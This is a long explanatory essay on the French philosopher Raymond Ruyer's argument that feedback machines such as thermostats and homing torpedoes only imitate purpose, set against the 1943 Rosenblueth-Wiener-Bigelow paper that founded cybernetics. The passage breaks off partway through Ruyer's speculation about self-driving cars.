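# Raymond Ruyer on Feedback Machines and Purpose

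## What did the 1943 paper claim, and who was Raymond Ruyer?

Raymond Ruyer (1902–1987) was a French philosopher who denied that self-correcting machines, such as thermostats, ships' steering engines and homing torpedoes, have purposes of their own. The view he opposed goes back to a January 1943 paper in which the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that purpose is a feature of observable behaviour, and that some machines have it just as animals do. Ruyer replied that these machines only carry out purposes that people have given them, and that real purpose is activity guided by an ideal.

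Teleology, or explanation by goals, had a bad reputation among scientists at the time. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) attributed this mainly to an old assumption that a goal is a cause that comes later in time than its effect. They thought scientists had rightly rejected such causes but had rejected the notion of purpose along with them. The paper tries to restore the notion of purpose without assuming that a cause can come after its effect.

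### Purpose seen from outside

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" begins with a method it calls behaviouristic, which considers an object apart from its surroundings. The object's output is any change it produces in those surroundings, and its input is any outside event that modifies it. The behaviourist studies the output and its relation to the input, ignoring what the object is made of and how its parts fit together. The paper calls the study of those things functional analysis. Behaviour means any change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, that an observer can detect from outside. By that definition a thrown stone behaves, so the term is of little use until behaviour is sorted into kinds.

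They first sort behaviour by the source of its energy. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy of its output. In passive behaviour, the energy comes from outside the object. A thrown stone gets its energy from the thrower's arm, and a soaring bird steers using energy that stays in the air around it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. An act is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event, as when a torpedo strikes a ship. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague and calls the definition largely meaningless in operational terms, but keeps the concept because it is useful. Its supporting example is someone who decides to drink a glass of water.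 The person selects the purpose, and the movements follow automatically, without any order to particular muscles to contract in a certain sequence. This is an odd basis for a behaviourist paper, because it relies on people's awareness of their own voluntary acts, which an outside observer cannot record.

Rosenblueth and colleagues do not count every machine as purposeful. A roulette wheel is built to have no purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not tend towards any final condition. A gun may serve a purpose, yet anyone can fire it at random, so reaching a goal is no part of how the gun itself works. Rosenblueth and colleagues set aside the purposes of the people who make and use machines, which are the only purposes the clock and the gun have. They call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, a type of machine engineers called a servomechanism,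 "intrinsically purposeful" because they hold that its own behaviour has a purpose. Ruyer's dispute with them is largely over whether the torpedo, too, has only the purposes of its makers and users.

Engineers used the word "feedback" in two senses. In positive feedback, part of a device's output returns as input with the same sign and adds to the original signal, as in some amplifiers. In negative feedback, the gap between an object's position and its goal controls what the object does, and the correction shrinks the gap. Only negative feedback matters for the paper. The homing torpedo has it, because signals from the target keep altering the torpedo's course. A snake striking at a frog does not, because the strike is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. A machine that is aimed at a lamp but cannot detect light also lacks negative feedback.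 An observer could tell this machine from a light-seeking one by moving the lamp halfway through the run.

The 1943 paper calls purposeful behaviour with feedback teleological, and defines teleology as "purpose controlled by feed-back". It also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which is hard to reconcile with its class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. This most likely means that some signal from the goal has to arrive at some time. The snake sees the frog before it strikes, but gets no further signal from it during the strike.

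The last division is between behaviour that predicts and behaviour that does not. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to and shows no sign of anticipating where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. This is first-order prediction, because the cat has only one path to foresee. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also allow for the path of the stone, and shooting with a bow is of a higher order still. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many orders of prediction they can manage.

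"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concludes that the same behaviouristic analysis fits machines and living things. The historian Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes the paper as having erased the difference between machines, animals and humans. That is fair as a description of how it treats behaviour, but the paper also lists deep differences in structure. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids, machines chiefly of metal. A television receiver builds up its picture by scanning one point after another, while a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working side by side. "The ultimate model of a cat is of course another cat", the paper remarks. It argues that whether scientists should always study the two groups by the same methods depends on whether one group has some qualitatively distinct feature that the other lacks, and it reports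 that no such feature has appeared so far. But its method leaves out internal organisation, so it was unlikely to reveal such a feature if that is where the feature lies.

### A thermostat in numbers

The paper contains no worked example, but a household thermostat makes the idea concrete. Suppose someone sets the dial to 20 °C in a room at 17 °C, and suppose that each correction removes half of the remaining error. (Real thermostats mostly just switch the heating on and off. The halving rule is easier to follow, and the principle is the same.) The device compares two quantities, the present temperature T and the setting, and acts on the difference:

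next temperature = T + ½ × (20 − T)

| Correction | Temperature before | Error | Heat added | Temperature after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 °C | 3 °C | 1.5 °C | 18.5 °C |
| 2 | 18.5 °C | 1.5 °C | 0.75 °C | 19.25 °C |
| 3 | 19.25 °C | 0.75 °C | 0.375 °C | 19.625 °C |
| 4 | 19.625 °C | 0.375 °C | 0.1875 °C | 19.8125 °C |

After n corrections the error is 3 × (½)ⁿ degrees, which is less than a tenth of a degree after five. Everything on the right-hand side of the rule exists at the moment of correction. T is the current thermometer reading, and 20 is the position of a dial that somebody turned earlier. If a window blows open and the room never reaches 20 °C, the device still follows the same rule, so the future state cannot be what makes it act, even though an onlooker would naturally say that the system is trying to reach 20 °C.

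That is how "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" can allow for goals without backward causation. Prediction doesn't require backward causation either, because a machine that aims at a target's future position calculates it from where the target has already been. The paper therefore contrasts teleology, as it defines the term, with non-teleology, not with determinism. A thermostat is as deterministic as a falling brick. It corrects the temperature but never the setting, which comes from whoever turned the dial.

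Feedback can also make errors grow. If each correction is two and a half times the error instead of half of it, the room goes from 17 °C to 24.5 °C, down to 13.25 °C, and up to about 30 °C. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots its moving target in this way, and they compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. The patient seems well at rest, but when he is asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, he swings it more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. They suggest that the main job of the cerebellum in purposeful movement is to control this kind of feedback.

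### From anti-aircraft guns to cybernetics

The comparison with the patient came out of war work. Wiener (1948) explains in *Cybernetics* that aircraft had become so fast, relative to the shells fired at them, that gunners had to aim at where a plane would be when the shell arrived. He and Bigelow worked on an apparatus to predict that position. A pilot under fire will swerve, but too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane, and under stress he tends to do what he was trained to do. His flight path was therefore perhaps partly predictable. Because a person flew the plane and another usually operated the gun, Wiener and Bigelow needed a mathematical description of human action that they could build into the machinery, and they came to think that feedback was an extremely important part of human action.

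They then reasoned that if voluntary movement depends on feedback, too much feedback should cause uncontrollable swings, as it does in a badly adjusted steering engine. They asked Rosenblueth whether any illness had this effect. He answered at once that physicians knew of one, called purpose tremor, which often accompanied injury to the cerebellum. Wiener considered this a most significant confirmation. He also described the opposite problem, too little feedback, in patients whose syphilis has destroyed the nerve pathways that report the position of the legs. These patients watch their feet as they walk and fall over if blindfolded.

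This is good evidence that human movement runs on feedback loops, but much weaker evidence that purpose consists in having one. The patient with the tremor still intends to drink the water even though his feedback loop is failing.

Wiener reports that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify building a special gun predictor for curved flight, although the mathematics proved useful elsewhere. The idea of purpose as feedback was far more successful. Rosenblueth presented it at a meeting in New York in 1942, before the paper was in print, and by the summer of 1947 Wiener and his colleagues had chosen the name cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman, for the whole study of control and communication in machines and animals. Pickering points out that engineers had used negative feedback since the steam-engine governors of the nineteenth century, and that the new field began by generalising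 it as widely as possible. Wiener's book of 1948 extended the picture to computing, information theory and psychiatry. He wrote it at the request of Freymann, a Mexican at the French publishing firm Hermann, whom he met in 1947 while in France for a mathematics conference in Nancy.

### Raymond Ruyer

Ruyer taught philosophy in Nancy for most of his career. Born in the village of Plainfaing in the Vosges, he studied at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and began as a mechanist. According to Vaillant (2021), in *Raymond Ruyer, l’impatience métaphysique*, his 1930 thesis sketched a revised form of mechanism meant to account for matter, life and mind together, and he moved away from it within a few years. Captured in 1940, he spent four years in a German camp for officers in Austria, where the prisoners ran their own university. The first book to come out of these years was *Éléments de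 psycho-biologie* (1946). One of his fellow prisoners was the embryologist Étienne Wolff, and embryology gave Ruyer his favourite evidence. According to ODI Philosophy's *Raymond Ruyer (1902–1987) French Philosopher*, experimenters had found that when they moved cells from one place to another in a very young embryo, the cells developed to suit their new position. Ruyer saw this as purposeful activity, older than any brain, though a reader of the 1943 paper might take it for a feedback mechanism.

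Ruyer then set out his full theory of purpose, which French philosophers call finality, in *Néo-finalisme* (1952). Two years later he challenged the cyberneticians directly in *La cybernétique et l'origine de l'information* (1954). The enlarged edition of 1968 adds a chapter on the problems of cybernetics as of 1967, the year some scholars give for the whole edition. He retired in 1972, and by the end of the century all his books were out of print. Alyosha Edlebi's English translation of the first book, *Neofinalism*, appeared in 2016. The English translation of the cybernetics book, *Cybernetics and the Origin of Information* (2023), went on sale that December with 2024 as its official year of publication. Ruyer had cut some passages of the 1954 text when he revised it, and the four translators restored them in square brackets. Gagnon (2024), in *Ruyer and his Elements towards a Metaphysics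 of Information’s Origination*, calls this decision debatable because Ruyer had probably come to think some of the passages misguided.

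## What did Ruyer mean by true finality?

Ruyer opens *Néo-finalisme* with an argument he calls the axiological cogito, which holds that nobody can consistently deny the existence of purpose. "Axiological" means concerned with values, and "cogito" refers to Descartes's argument that he could not doubt his own thinking without thinking. Ruyer's closer model was the nineteenth-century French philosopher Jules Lequier. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jules Lequyer (Lequier)*, Lequier called freedom "the first truth" that all genuine inquiry into truth requires.

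### The axiological cogito

Suppose a scientist states that nothing has any purpose or meaning. Ruyer's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The scientist is asserting something, and to assert something is to put it forward as true.
2. Truth is a standard that an assertion can meet or miss. It is a value, and a mere physical event neither meets nor misses it.
3. So the scientist is engaged in an activity guided by a value, which is what Ruyer means by purposeful activity.
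4. At least one purposeful activity therefore exists, and the scientist's statement is false.

In *La finalité-harmonie*, Conrad (2017) cites a similar remark by the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, that scientists whose purpose is to prove that they have no purpose make an interesting subject of study. Ruyer knew the remark and granted that it was equivalent to his own starting point, that it is absurd to mean something by saying that nothing has meaning, but he thought it less decisive.

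The scientist's claim contradicts the act of making it, as when someone says aloud "I am not speaking". That sentence is false whenever anyone speaks it, but the situation it describes is possible. So the argument shows only that there is purpose wherever somebody argues, not throughout nature. It also doesn't refute Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who never denied purpose. They could accept the conclusion and add that aiming at truth is a complicated kind of error correction.

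The argument depends mostly on its second step. As Conrad explains it, a brain described purely as a chain of physical and chemical effects does not succeed or fail at anything, so a physicist's explanations cannot be products of the brain as the physicist describes it. A mechanist can answer that a pocket calculator is also a chain of physical effects, and its answers are still right or wrong. Ruyer would presumably reply that they are right or wrong only for people who use it to do sums. The cogito alone can't settle that disagreement.

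The argument does give Ruyer a different starting question. Philosophers usually ask how minds could arise in a mechanical world, but he asks what brains and bodies must be like, given that purposeful activity certainly exists and that people with brains engage in it. He says human beings are not "metaphysical foundlings". They come from embryos, and embryos from single cells, so he looks for purpose in those too. This step is much bolder than the cogito, and it doesn't prove that embryos or cells have purposes. Purpose might have emerged at some stage from things that had none, as liquid water consists of molecules that are not themselves liquid. Ruyer thought that calling this "emergence" named the mystery without explaining it.

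### True forms and aggregates

Smith (2017) explains in *Raymond Ruyer and the Metaphysics of Absolute Forms* that Ruyer divided nature into true forms, which hold themselves together, and aggregates, which are only collections. This differs from the usual division between the living and the lifeless. Molecules, viruses, cells, embryos and brains are true forms, while clouds, gases, crowds and rock formations are aggregates. They can't be reliably told apart by appearance. A nebula, a rainbow, a metal ball, a soap bubble and a resting amoeba can all look round, but what holds them together differs in each case.

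A true form also never stops forming itself. A clock is finished once the clockmaker has fitted the last part, and then it only runs, whereas an amoeba is never finished. It has no stomach or nerves, yet it digests, steers itself and acquires habits. Ruyer said something similar even of atoms, because physicists had come to describe them as patterns of activity rather than tiny lumps. He claimed that atoms, molecules and organisms each act as one thing, but he did not mean that atoms are little minds, and he called it absurd to suppose that a molecule has the same kind of unity as an organism.

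He illustrates this with a famous advertisement for Ripolin paint, in which three painters stand in a row, each painting on the back of the man in front. *Finalism's Family Feud* (2024), a blog post about the book, quotes the passage at length. Ruyer imagines the first man as a sophisticated automaton made of cogs and "dynamic systems of equilibrium". The second is a living man who is deaf, blind and temporarily without mental life. The third man watches the other two. Ruyer argues that the automaton is a single whole only in the third man's perception, since it is an assembly of parts that other people must maintain and repair. The second man needs no spectator to be a whole, because his body maintains its own structure. His stomach, for instance, does not digest itself. The third man has the same kind of living body, and he also perceives.

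So Ruyer puts life before consciousness in the everyday sense, since even an unconscious man has the unity that the automaton lacks. The mention of equilibrium suggests that he already had self-regulating machines in mind in 1952. But the need for outside repair is a feature of particular machines that engineers might remove. His deeper claim is that parts which act on one another step by step never form a single thing. He needs a more difficult concept to explain what would.

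### Absolute survey

That concept is *survol absolu*, or absolute survey, and Ruyer's main example of it is the visual field. To see a table, or a photograph of one, a person has to look at it from some distance. But nobody looks at their own field of view from a distance. If seeing required an inner spectator looking at an inner picture, that spectator would also have a field of view, which would require a second spectator, and so on without end. Ruyer concludes that the visual field is present to itself, with all its details at once, and that nobody surveys it from outside. Posteraro's *Raymond Ruyer* (2021), in the Online Dictionary of Intercultural Philosophy, quotes him: "I am simultaneously in all the locations of my visual field."

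According to Conrad, Ruyer traces the idea of an inner spectator to the way people look at things. They turn their heads and step closer to get a good view, then imagine the same arrangement inside the head, with a small self facing a screen. Ruyer calls this a *mise en scène*, or staging. He also warns against saying that a living form perceives itself, as if it were looking in a mirror. In a passage that *Finalism's Family Feud* quotes, he writes that this basic consciousness "is not knowledge; it is being".

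Ruyer contrasts objects lying on a table with a person's view of them. The objects will never tidy themselves, but they already have an order in the person's view, because the person is doing something and sees them as useful, ugly or in the way. Conrad adds the example of a draught that happens to blow scattered printed pages into the right sequence. The pages stay in sequence only if someone recognises that it is right and shuts the window before the next gust.

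Ruyer can accept that people take in a scene bit by bit, because his claim is about the view they have once they've taken it in. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who turned to cybernetics in the 1940s, described sight in this way, as Claparède-Petitpierre (2023) recounts in *Le servo-mécanisme et l'amibe*: the eyes sweep the scene constantly and the brain works out the objects from differences in light. It is harder for Ruyer to justify drawing conclusions about tissue from experience. A scene may seem present all at once even though the brain assembles it piece by piece. Ruyer also attributes absolute survey to embryos, which can't report what they experience, if they experience anything.

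### Themes, and why they are not plans

Ruyer calls the meaning that organises an activity its "theme". Posteraro gives the example of someone writing a paragraph. The theme runs through all the sentences and guides the writer's fingers, but no single word contains it. Similarly, no single moment contains a melody. Ruyer calls themes trans-spatial, meaning that they belong to an order of meanings and values that has no location in space and time. An activity gives them a location there step by step. He often compares themes to memories, which can guide a whole performance once something triggers them. He thought that each species has such memories, and that an embryo draws on them without having lived through anything it could remember.

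Conrad's article is largely a warning against thinking of a theme as a plan in somebody's mind. Following Ruyer, he distinguishes finality as intention from finality as harmony. In finality as intention, someone forms an idea of a goal and then acts on it, like a man who tells his friends what he wants to do tomorrow. Ruyer accepts that this happens in human life but considers it secondary, a way of talking about purposeful activity. Finality as harmony is the activity itself finding its form, as an improvising musician finds the chord that fits the tune. Ruyer imagines a keyboard that finds its chords without a pianist.

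Conrad also uses the example of Henri-Georges Clouzot's film of Picasso at work, in which the picture seems to paint itself. The picture changes, sometimes drastically, and a viewer can see the purpose in its progress. Conrad remarks that if Picasso had followed a complete plan, he would have finished the picture before he began it.

This clears Ruyer of the charge that he puts a tiny engineer inside every embryo. However, elsewhere in *Néo-finalisme* he says that species invent themselves over time but that this invention is "guided, predestined", which is hard to reconcile with improvisation.

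Harmony is also more than balance, because a purposeful activity reaches a result that is good by some standard. A thin layer of liquid may settle into hexagonal cells when heated, but Conrad, speaking for Ruyer, sees no purpose in that, since the liquid has only reached an equilibrium. By this test, a room that settles at 20 °C has likewise reached an equilibrium, but that doesn't make 20 °C a good temperature.

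### The embryo that builds a brain

Ruyer's main evidence for purpose without a planner is the embryo. He was impressed by experiments in which transplanted cells adapted to a new position, which Posteraro credits to the embryologists Hans Driesch and Hans Spemann. Posteraro explains that cells can adapt this way only for a time. At first, a patch of cells is only "presumed" to become a particular organ. Its future becomes fixed at a later stage, which embryologists call determination. If an experimenter moves the patch after that, it develops as if it were still in its old place. Visible differences between organs appear only after determination. Ruyer calls the early state equipotential, meaning that a part can still become any of several things. He describes development as a theme that grows more specific: first a foot, then a left foot, then this left foot.

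The embryo also builds a nervous system before it has one to use. Ruyer regards this as purposeful work, and since it happens without a brain, he concludes that purpose does not originate in the brain. In his view, the brain's role is to carry purposeful activity from the inside of the body to the outside.

Cooking is his favourite example. A cook begins to break food down with fire and pans, and the stomach finishes breaking it down. In a line that Smith quotes, Ruyer says it is impossible to see purpose in "the invention of cooking utensils" and deny it to the organs of digestion. He therefore describes an internal circuit, in which the body forms its own organs, and external circuits, which pass through the outside world. Some external circuits are instinctive, as when a squirrel stores nuts, and others are intelligent, as when people can or refrigerate meat. Both continue what the body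 does when it stores fat. Blanchard (2016), in *Ruyer et le transhumanisme*, notes that Henri Bergson and Karl Marx had already described tools as a continuation of the body.

Ruyer is surely right that a brain cannot direct its own first construction. But he also needs the making of a stomach to be purposeful in the same sense as the making of a saucepan, which a mechanist will deny. Darwinians, for instance, hold that natural selection can fit a stomach to its work without anything having aimed at the result.

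### Fleeing by any means

Ruyer also drew a different kind of evidence from adult animals. In *L'animal, l'homme, la fonction symbolique*, Ruyer (1964) reports amputation experiments from a textbook by the psychologist David Katz. Insects that had lost several legs kept walking on the rest, coordinating them in an entirely new way. The adjustment could be instantaneous. Some insects that had lost all their legs pulled themselves along with their mandibles, and a guinea pig that had lost all its legs tried to roll in the right direction. Ruyer took this to mean that an animal's movements follow the general theme of what it is doing, and that the theme does not prescribe particular muscles.

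He says the same of flight from danger. Fleeing means wanting to get away "d'une manière ou d'une autre" (one way or another), not just making movements that happen to carry the body away quickly. Claparède-Petitpierre adds that the animal may run, jump, swim, crawl or fly. He contrasts this thematic response with an automatic one such as the knee jerk, in which a tap on the knee always produces the same kick.

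Teachers of movement seem to rely on themes too. Ruyer mentions a swimming instructor who tells a pupil learning the crawl to move the arms as if each hand held a ten-kilogram weight, and the legs as if a shark were close behind. The instructor doesn't list the muscles to use, and the pupil couldn't follow such a list.

These examples are good evidence against mechanisms in which a stimulus sets off a fixed series of movements, but weaker evidence against feedback. If the timing of each leg depends on signals from the other legs and on the load it carries, losing one leg changes those signals, and a new gait can appear at once without any idea of walking. Ruyer knew that machines could do something comparable, since a few pages later he mentions the homeostat, a device that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built to find a new stable state after a disturbance. The mandibles and the rolling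 guinea pig are harder to explain this way, because the animal turns to a part of its body that doesn't normally do the job. But Ruyer gives no numbers, and two cases from a textbook can't show how often animals make such substitutions.

Reynolds and Roffe, in *Captivated by life*, have a different worry, that Ruyer gives the environment too small a role. Ruyer insists that outside events act on an animal as signals that call up a theme, and never simply cause a response. Reynolds and Roffe think that if the animal's own themes account for nearly everything it does, the animal is strangely cut off from its surroundings.

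### What genes and signals explain

The embryology in *Néo-finalisme* is old. Reynolds and Roffe point out that Ruyer's main books of the 1950s do not mention DNA, whose structure James Watson and Francis Crick worked out in 1953. Biologists can now explain much of what impressed him. Some cells in an embryo release signalling molecules, which become scarcer with distance. Other cells switch particular genes on or off depending on how much of the signal reaches them. A patch of young cells moved to a new position receives new signals, so it develops to suit its new neighbours. Later, the genes keep one another on or off in a stable pattern, so the cells continue to develop as they would have in their original position even when an experimenter moves them.

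Ruyer discussed genetics in his later work, and Reynolds and Roffe collect several of his objections. One is that genes may explain why a cat has a cat's liver, but not why certain cells become liver and others become a paw. Signalling explains this fairly directly, since cells with the same genes switch on different ones in different places. Ruyer also argued that a damaged gene can disrupt development even if the healthy gene doesn't explain it, just as a missing tool can delay building a house even though the tool doesn't explain the house. That is a fair warning about experiments that only disable genes, but biologists can also switch genes on and make body parts grow. In 1995 Walter Gehring's group in Basel switched on a single gene in parts of fruit fly larvae where it is normally silent, and the flies grew extra eyes on their legs and wings.

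A defender of Ruyer can answer even this objection with his claim that the chemicals which start off an organ are triggers, not causes, and work like a smell that brings back a memory. The eye experiment fits that claim surprisingly well, because when Gehring's group used the mouse version of the gene, the flies still grew fly eyes. The gene therefore cannot have contained the design of the eye it started.

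But biologists look for the rest of the explanation in the fly's other genes and the state of its cells, all of which are located in space. That leaves much less for a trans-spatial theme to explain. A defender of Ruyer can still say that a complete molecular account would describe how an eye forms without explaining what makes it good or defective. That argument is about standards and values, though, and no transplant experiment could decide it.

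## Why did Ruyer think a feedback machine only imitates purpose?

In *La cybernétique et l'origine de l'information*, Ruyer used his theory of purpose to argue that a feedback machine only imitates purpose. He accepted that a machine can correct its own errors, but pointed out that it doesn't decide what counts as an error. People decide that when they set the machine up, and again when they judge what it has done. For Ruyer, purpose lies in that deciding and judging, and the machine's corrections only serve it.

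### Whom was Ruyer answering?

The evidence ties the book more closely to Wiener's later work than to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, though it looks like a direct reply to them. Gagnon (2013), in *Que reste-t-il de la théologie à l'âge électronique ?*, reports that Ruyer could not believe Wiener's claim that information machines belong in "Bergsonian" time, the irreversible time of living things and evolution. Ruyer thought they belonged in "Newtonian" time, the time of clocks and planets. Wiener devotes the first chapter of *Cybernetics* to this contrast. The blog footnotes2plato, in *Part VI* of a series on mechanised intelligence, adds that Ruyer built on Wiener's admission that no operation on a message can increase the information it carries.

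The link to the 1943 paper is looser. Claparède-Petitpierre contrasts Ruyer's views with the paper, but he takes those views from a 1964 book and doesn't say that Ruyer was replying to the paper. Gagnon, reviewing the English translation, mentions the paper only to say that the American mathematician Warren Weaver objected to Wiener's project when he reacted to it. Gagnon also cites the scholar Alix Veilhan, who thinks that Ruyer was less in dialogue with Wiener and the other early theorists than busy developing his own philosophy. Gagnon suspects that this is not entirely fair. Ruyer was answering the idea that feedback explains purpose, whether or not he had the 1943 paper in mind.

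When a machine serves a purpose that belongs to its maker or user, that purpose can be called "borrowed purpose", though none of these commentators attributes the phrase to Ruyer. They report the terms "framing" and "auxiliary".

### Framing and framed activity

The bookseller Schweitzer Online lists the second chapter of the translation as "Framing Activities and Framed Mechanisms", and the argument depends on that distinction. A framed mechanism runs within limits. A framing activity sets the limits and judges the result. Someone who turns a dial to 20 °C, and later decides that the room is comfortable, is framing. The heating that switches on and off in between is framed. As commentators present it, the argument has five steps:

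1. A machine can regulate itself and hold a norm.
2. It does this from one part to the next and from one moment to the next, and never has the norm in view.
3. An activity outside the machine set the norm and judges the result.
4. If that activity were only another machine of the same kind, someone or something would have had to set its norm too.
5. The series must therefore end in an activity that an ideal guides.

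According to Blanchard, Ruyer accepted that an effect can alter the working of its own cause and that a device can maintain a norm automatically. Gagnon's review mentions a programmed device, discussed early in the book, that is far better than any person at avoiding a post directly in its way. So Ruyer would agree that a thermostat keeps a room near 20 °C without supervision, and that it does so better than a person tending a stove.

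Ruyer's objection begins with how the device works. In a simple thermostat, the temperature bends a metal strip until it closes a contact, which lets a current through and turns on the heating. Each part acts on its neighbour. The setting is one more part, since turning the dial changes how far the strip has to bend. If somebody turned the dial to 45 °C, the parts would act on one another just as before, even though the room would become unbearable. Blanchard says that such a device cannot survey itself so as to aim at the norm.

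Ruyer's phrase for this way of working is *de proche en proche*, roughly "from neighbour to neighbour". It covers processes that happen all at once as well as those that go step by step. In *La lecture et ses implications*, Ruyer discusses the machines that engineers call readers, which scan a document point by point to transmit it. He calls this pseudo-reading. A photograph records the whole document in an instant, but in his view it works from neighbour to neighbour just as much, because it reproduces each detail independently of the others. A thermostat with a million parts all working at once would therefore still lack absolute survey, the presence of the whole to itself that Ruyer found in the visual field.

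Ruyer later put the same contrast in terms of functioning and behaviour. In a 1964 passage that Claparède-Petitpierre quotes, he says a machine can only function, while even a single living cell can behave, because it improvises. An amoeba, for instance, pushes out a temporary foot wherever it needs one. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses the word "behaviour" in almost the opposite way, since it counts even a thrown stone as behaving.

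A cybernetician could reply that the thermostat does contain the norm, since the dial represents 20 °C and the device compares the room with the dial. Ruyer would have to say that representing a norm is different from having it in view, and here he relies most on *Néo-finalisme*. But brain cells act on their neighbours, as the thermostat's parts do, so readers who doubt that a brain is present to itself as a whole have little reason to think that a person's grasp of 20 °C differs in kind from the dial's representation of it.

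### Who decides that something has gone wrong?

The claim that the judging happens outside the device needs much less metaphysics. Suppose the thermometer reads three degrees too low. The heating stops when the reading is 20 °C, but the room is at 23 °C. Every part has obeyed the same physical laws as in an accurate thermostat. The device is faulty only because somebody wanted the room at 20 °C.

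Gagnon's 2013 article makes a related point about heat. Without heating, a warm house cools until it matches the air outside, which is equilibrium in the physicist's sense. Keeping it warmer is a forced balance, and people pay for it. In Gagnon's account, gaining or losing a degree has a price because the degree represents a value. He compares this to levelling a road, where the crew makes the surface even because they have a use for a flat road, rather than leaving the ground to settle naturally.

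The homing torpedo is a harder case. A torpedo that follows engine noise might turn back towards the submarine that fired it, correcting its course perfectly, which the crew would regard as a disaster. Ruyer could say that success and failure exist only for the crew. Rosenblueth and colleagues could say that the case helps them, because the torpedo is heading for something nobody wants it to hit, so its goal cannot simply be the crew's. I think they would be right that its behaviour has a direction of its own. But Ruyer's argument is about success, and having a direction doesn't make hitting the submarine a success for the torpedo.

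### The regress

Machines can also set and check other machines. Suppose a computer sets the dial to 20 °C by day and 16 °C at night, and checks the thermometer against a more accurate one. The room no longer needs a person to do this, but the computer now has its own norms, namely a schedule and a standard of accuracy. If another machine supplied those norms, it must have had settings too.

The series of machines could go on forever, but then nothing would explain why there are any settings at all. It could stop at a machine that got its setting by accident, but an accidental setting would determine where the machine settles without making that the right place. Ruyer chose a third option, that the series stops at something that can set a norm without having received one from another machine. Gagnon says it has to end at a consciousness like ours.

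Ruyer makes a parallel argument about messages. A telephone has nothing to transmit until people speak into it. In a passage that footnotes2plato quotes, he writes that if those people were machines of the same type, "we do not understand how messages could be sent".

Blanchard warns against reducing Ruyer's argument to the commonplace that machines don't build themselves. Even if they did, the question about norms would remain, and it applies to brains as well. Ruyer saw no essential difference between a technical norm and a biological one, or between a device that engineers built and one that grew. The loop that keeps a human body near 37 °C is therefore as much a framed mechanism as a thermostat. For Ruyer, the series ends with purposeful activity itself rather than with the brain, since an embryo builds its brain without already having one.

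This seems to conflict with Gagnon's "consciousness like ours", but the two readings are compatible if the series of machines ends with people but norms don't originate with them. Ruyer writes that the "I" is "not an absolute origin", though it is more than a relay.

The regress shows that adding more thermostats never explains why 20 °C is the right temperature. It is less successful at showing that only an ideal could end the series. Natural selection might explain why bodies keep to 37 °C, and it is neither a machine with a setting nor a mere accident. Ruyer needs his whole account of life to exclude that answer, and the regress adds no support for that account.

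### Correction by an ideal

Ruyer thought that human purpose also involves feedback, but that people correct themselves by reference to a value. He called this axiological feedback. Gagnon (2016), in *Ruyer, la pensée de l’espace et la métaphore fondatrice de la connaissance*, explains that Ruyer defined it as value, and that values in his sense impose themselves on the world rather than adjust to it. If someone moves a thermostat's setting from 20 °C to 16 °C, 16 °C becomes the norm, but a pupil who gives up on a sum after repeatedly getting it wrong hasn't changed the correct answer.

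According to Gagnon's 2013 article, Ruyer based his reply on learning, because to learn is to set up a new feedback circuit. Someone learning the violin, for example, can't at first hear that a note is flat. After some months her finger shifts before she has noticed anything, and the circuit from ear to finger now works much like a thermostat. But that circuit could not have guided its own construction, since it didn't exist yet. Instead, she was following a sense, vague at first, of how the note ought to sound. Gagnon describes the learner as readjusting to an ideal, or as following something still half in shadow.

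Ruyer himself used the example of a violinist in 1964 to show what a skill becomes once someone has it. He says, in a passage Claparède-Petitpierre quotes, that the practised player has a second violin in the cortex, made of embodied know-how instead of wood and glue.

A machine can also set up new circuits. Ashby's homeostat changed its own connections until it became stable, so rewiring alone doesn't separate people from machines. But Ashby set the limits within which the homeostat counted as stable in advance, whereas the violinist can decide that the tone she has worked towards for years is dull and start working towards another.

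Gagnon reads mechanical feedback as an impoverished version of this true feedback, a projection of it into geometric space. A cube's shadow shows edges and corners but not the cube's depth. Similarly, a thermostat keeps the outline of purposeful correction (a norm, a gap and an adjustment) but loses the reason for having the norm. Gagnon (2018), in *La réalité du champ axiologique*, says that for Ruyer mechanistic cybernetics was an inverted reading of true feedback. Wiener's followers started from the servomechanism and treated human purpose as a complicated case of it, whereas Ruyer started from human purpose and treated the servomechanism as what remains when most of that purpose is gone.

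In a 1958 text summarised in Gagnon's review, Ruyer grants that a diagram of a voluntary act resembles one of an automatic machine. But he argues that a person sees all the possible paths together and can pick one because it is good. He also holds that there is an ideal beyond the "ideals" of the regulators. For example, a householder can weigh having a warm room against wearing a jumper and paying a smaller bill, while a thermostat only passes through whatever temperatures the room reaches.

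Gagnon, who is sympathetic to Ruyer, admits that scientists will rightly ask how anyone could detect contact with such an ideal. Ruyer's evidence comes from the experience of learning and choosing, but a cybernetician can treat both, along with aiming at truth, as more error correction.

### The car that looks for scenic roads

Ruyer applied the argument to self-driving cars, which didn't yet exist. Woodward, who helped to translate the book, quotes several of these passages in *Raymond Ruyer Test Drives a Tesla*. Ruyer suggests that radar or photoelectric cells could control the steering, and that a device responding to sound could control the speed. He finds it hard to conceive of a car with a single button marked "maximum speed according to the circumstances", though he allows that engineers might come ever closer to it.

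He then describes what people who fear the mechanisation of humanity seem to expect. Cars will first have automatic steering. Then they will follow a road by themselves, according to a programme, while their owners stay at home. Later they will choose their own route from roads that a guidebook marks as scenic. Finally they will explore the roads and decide for themselves which ones are scenic.

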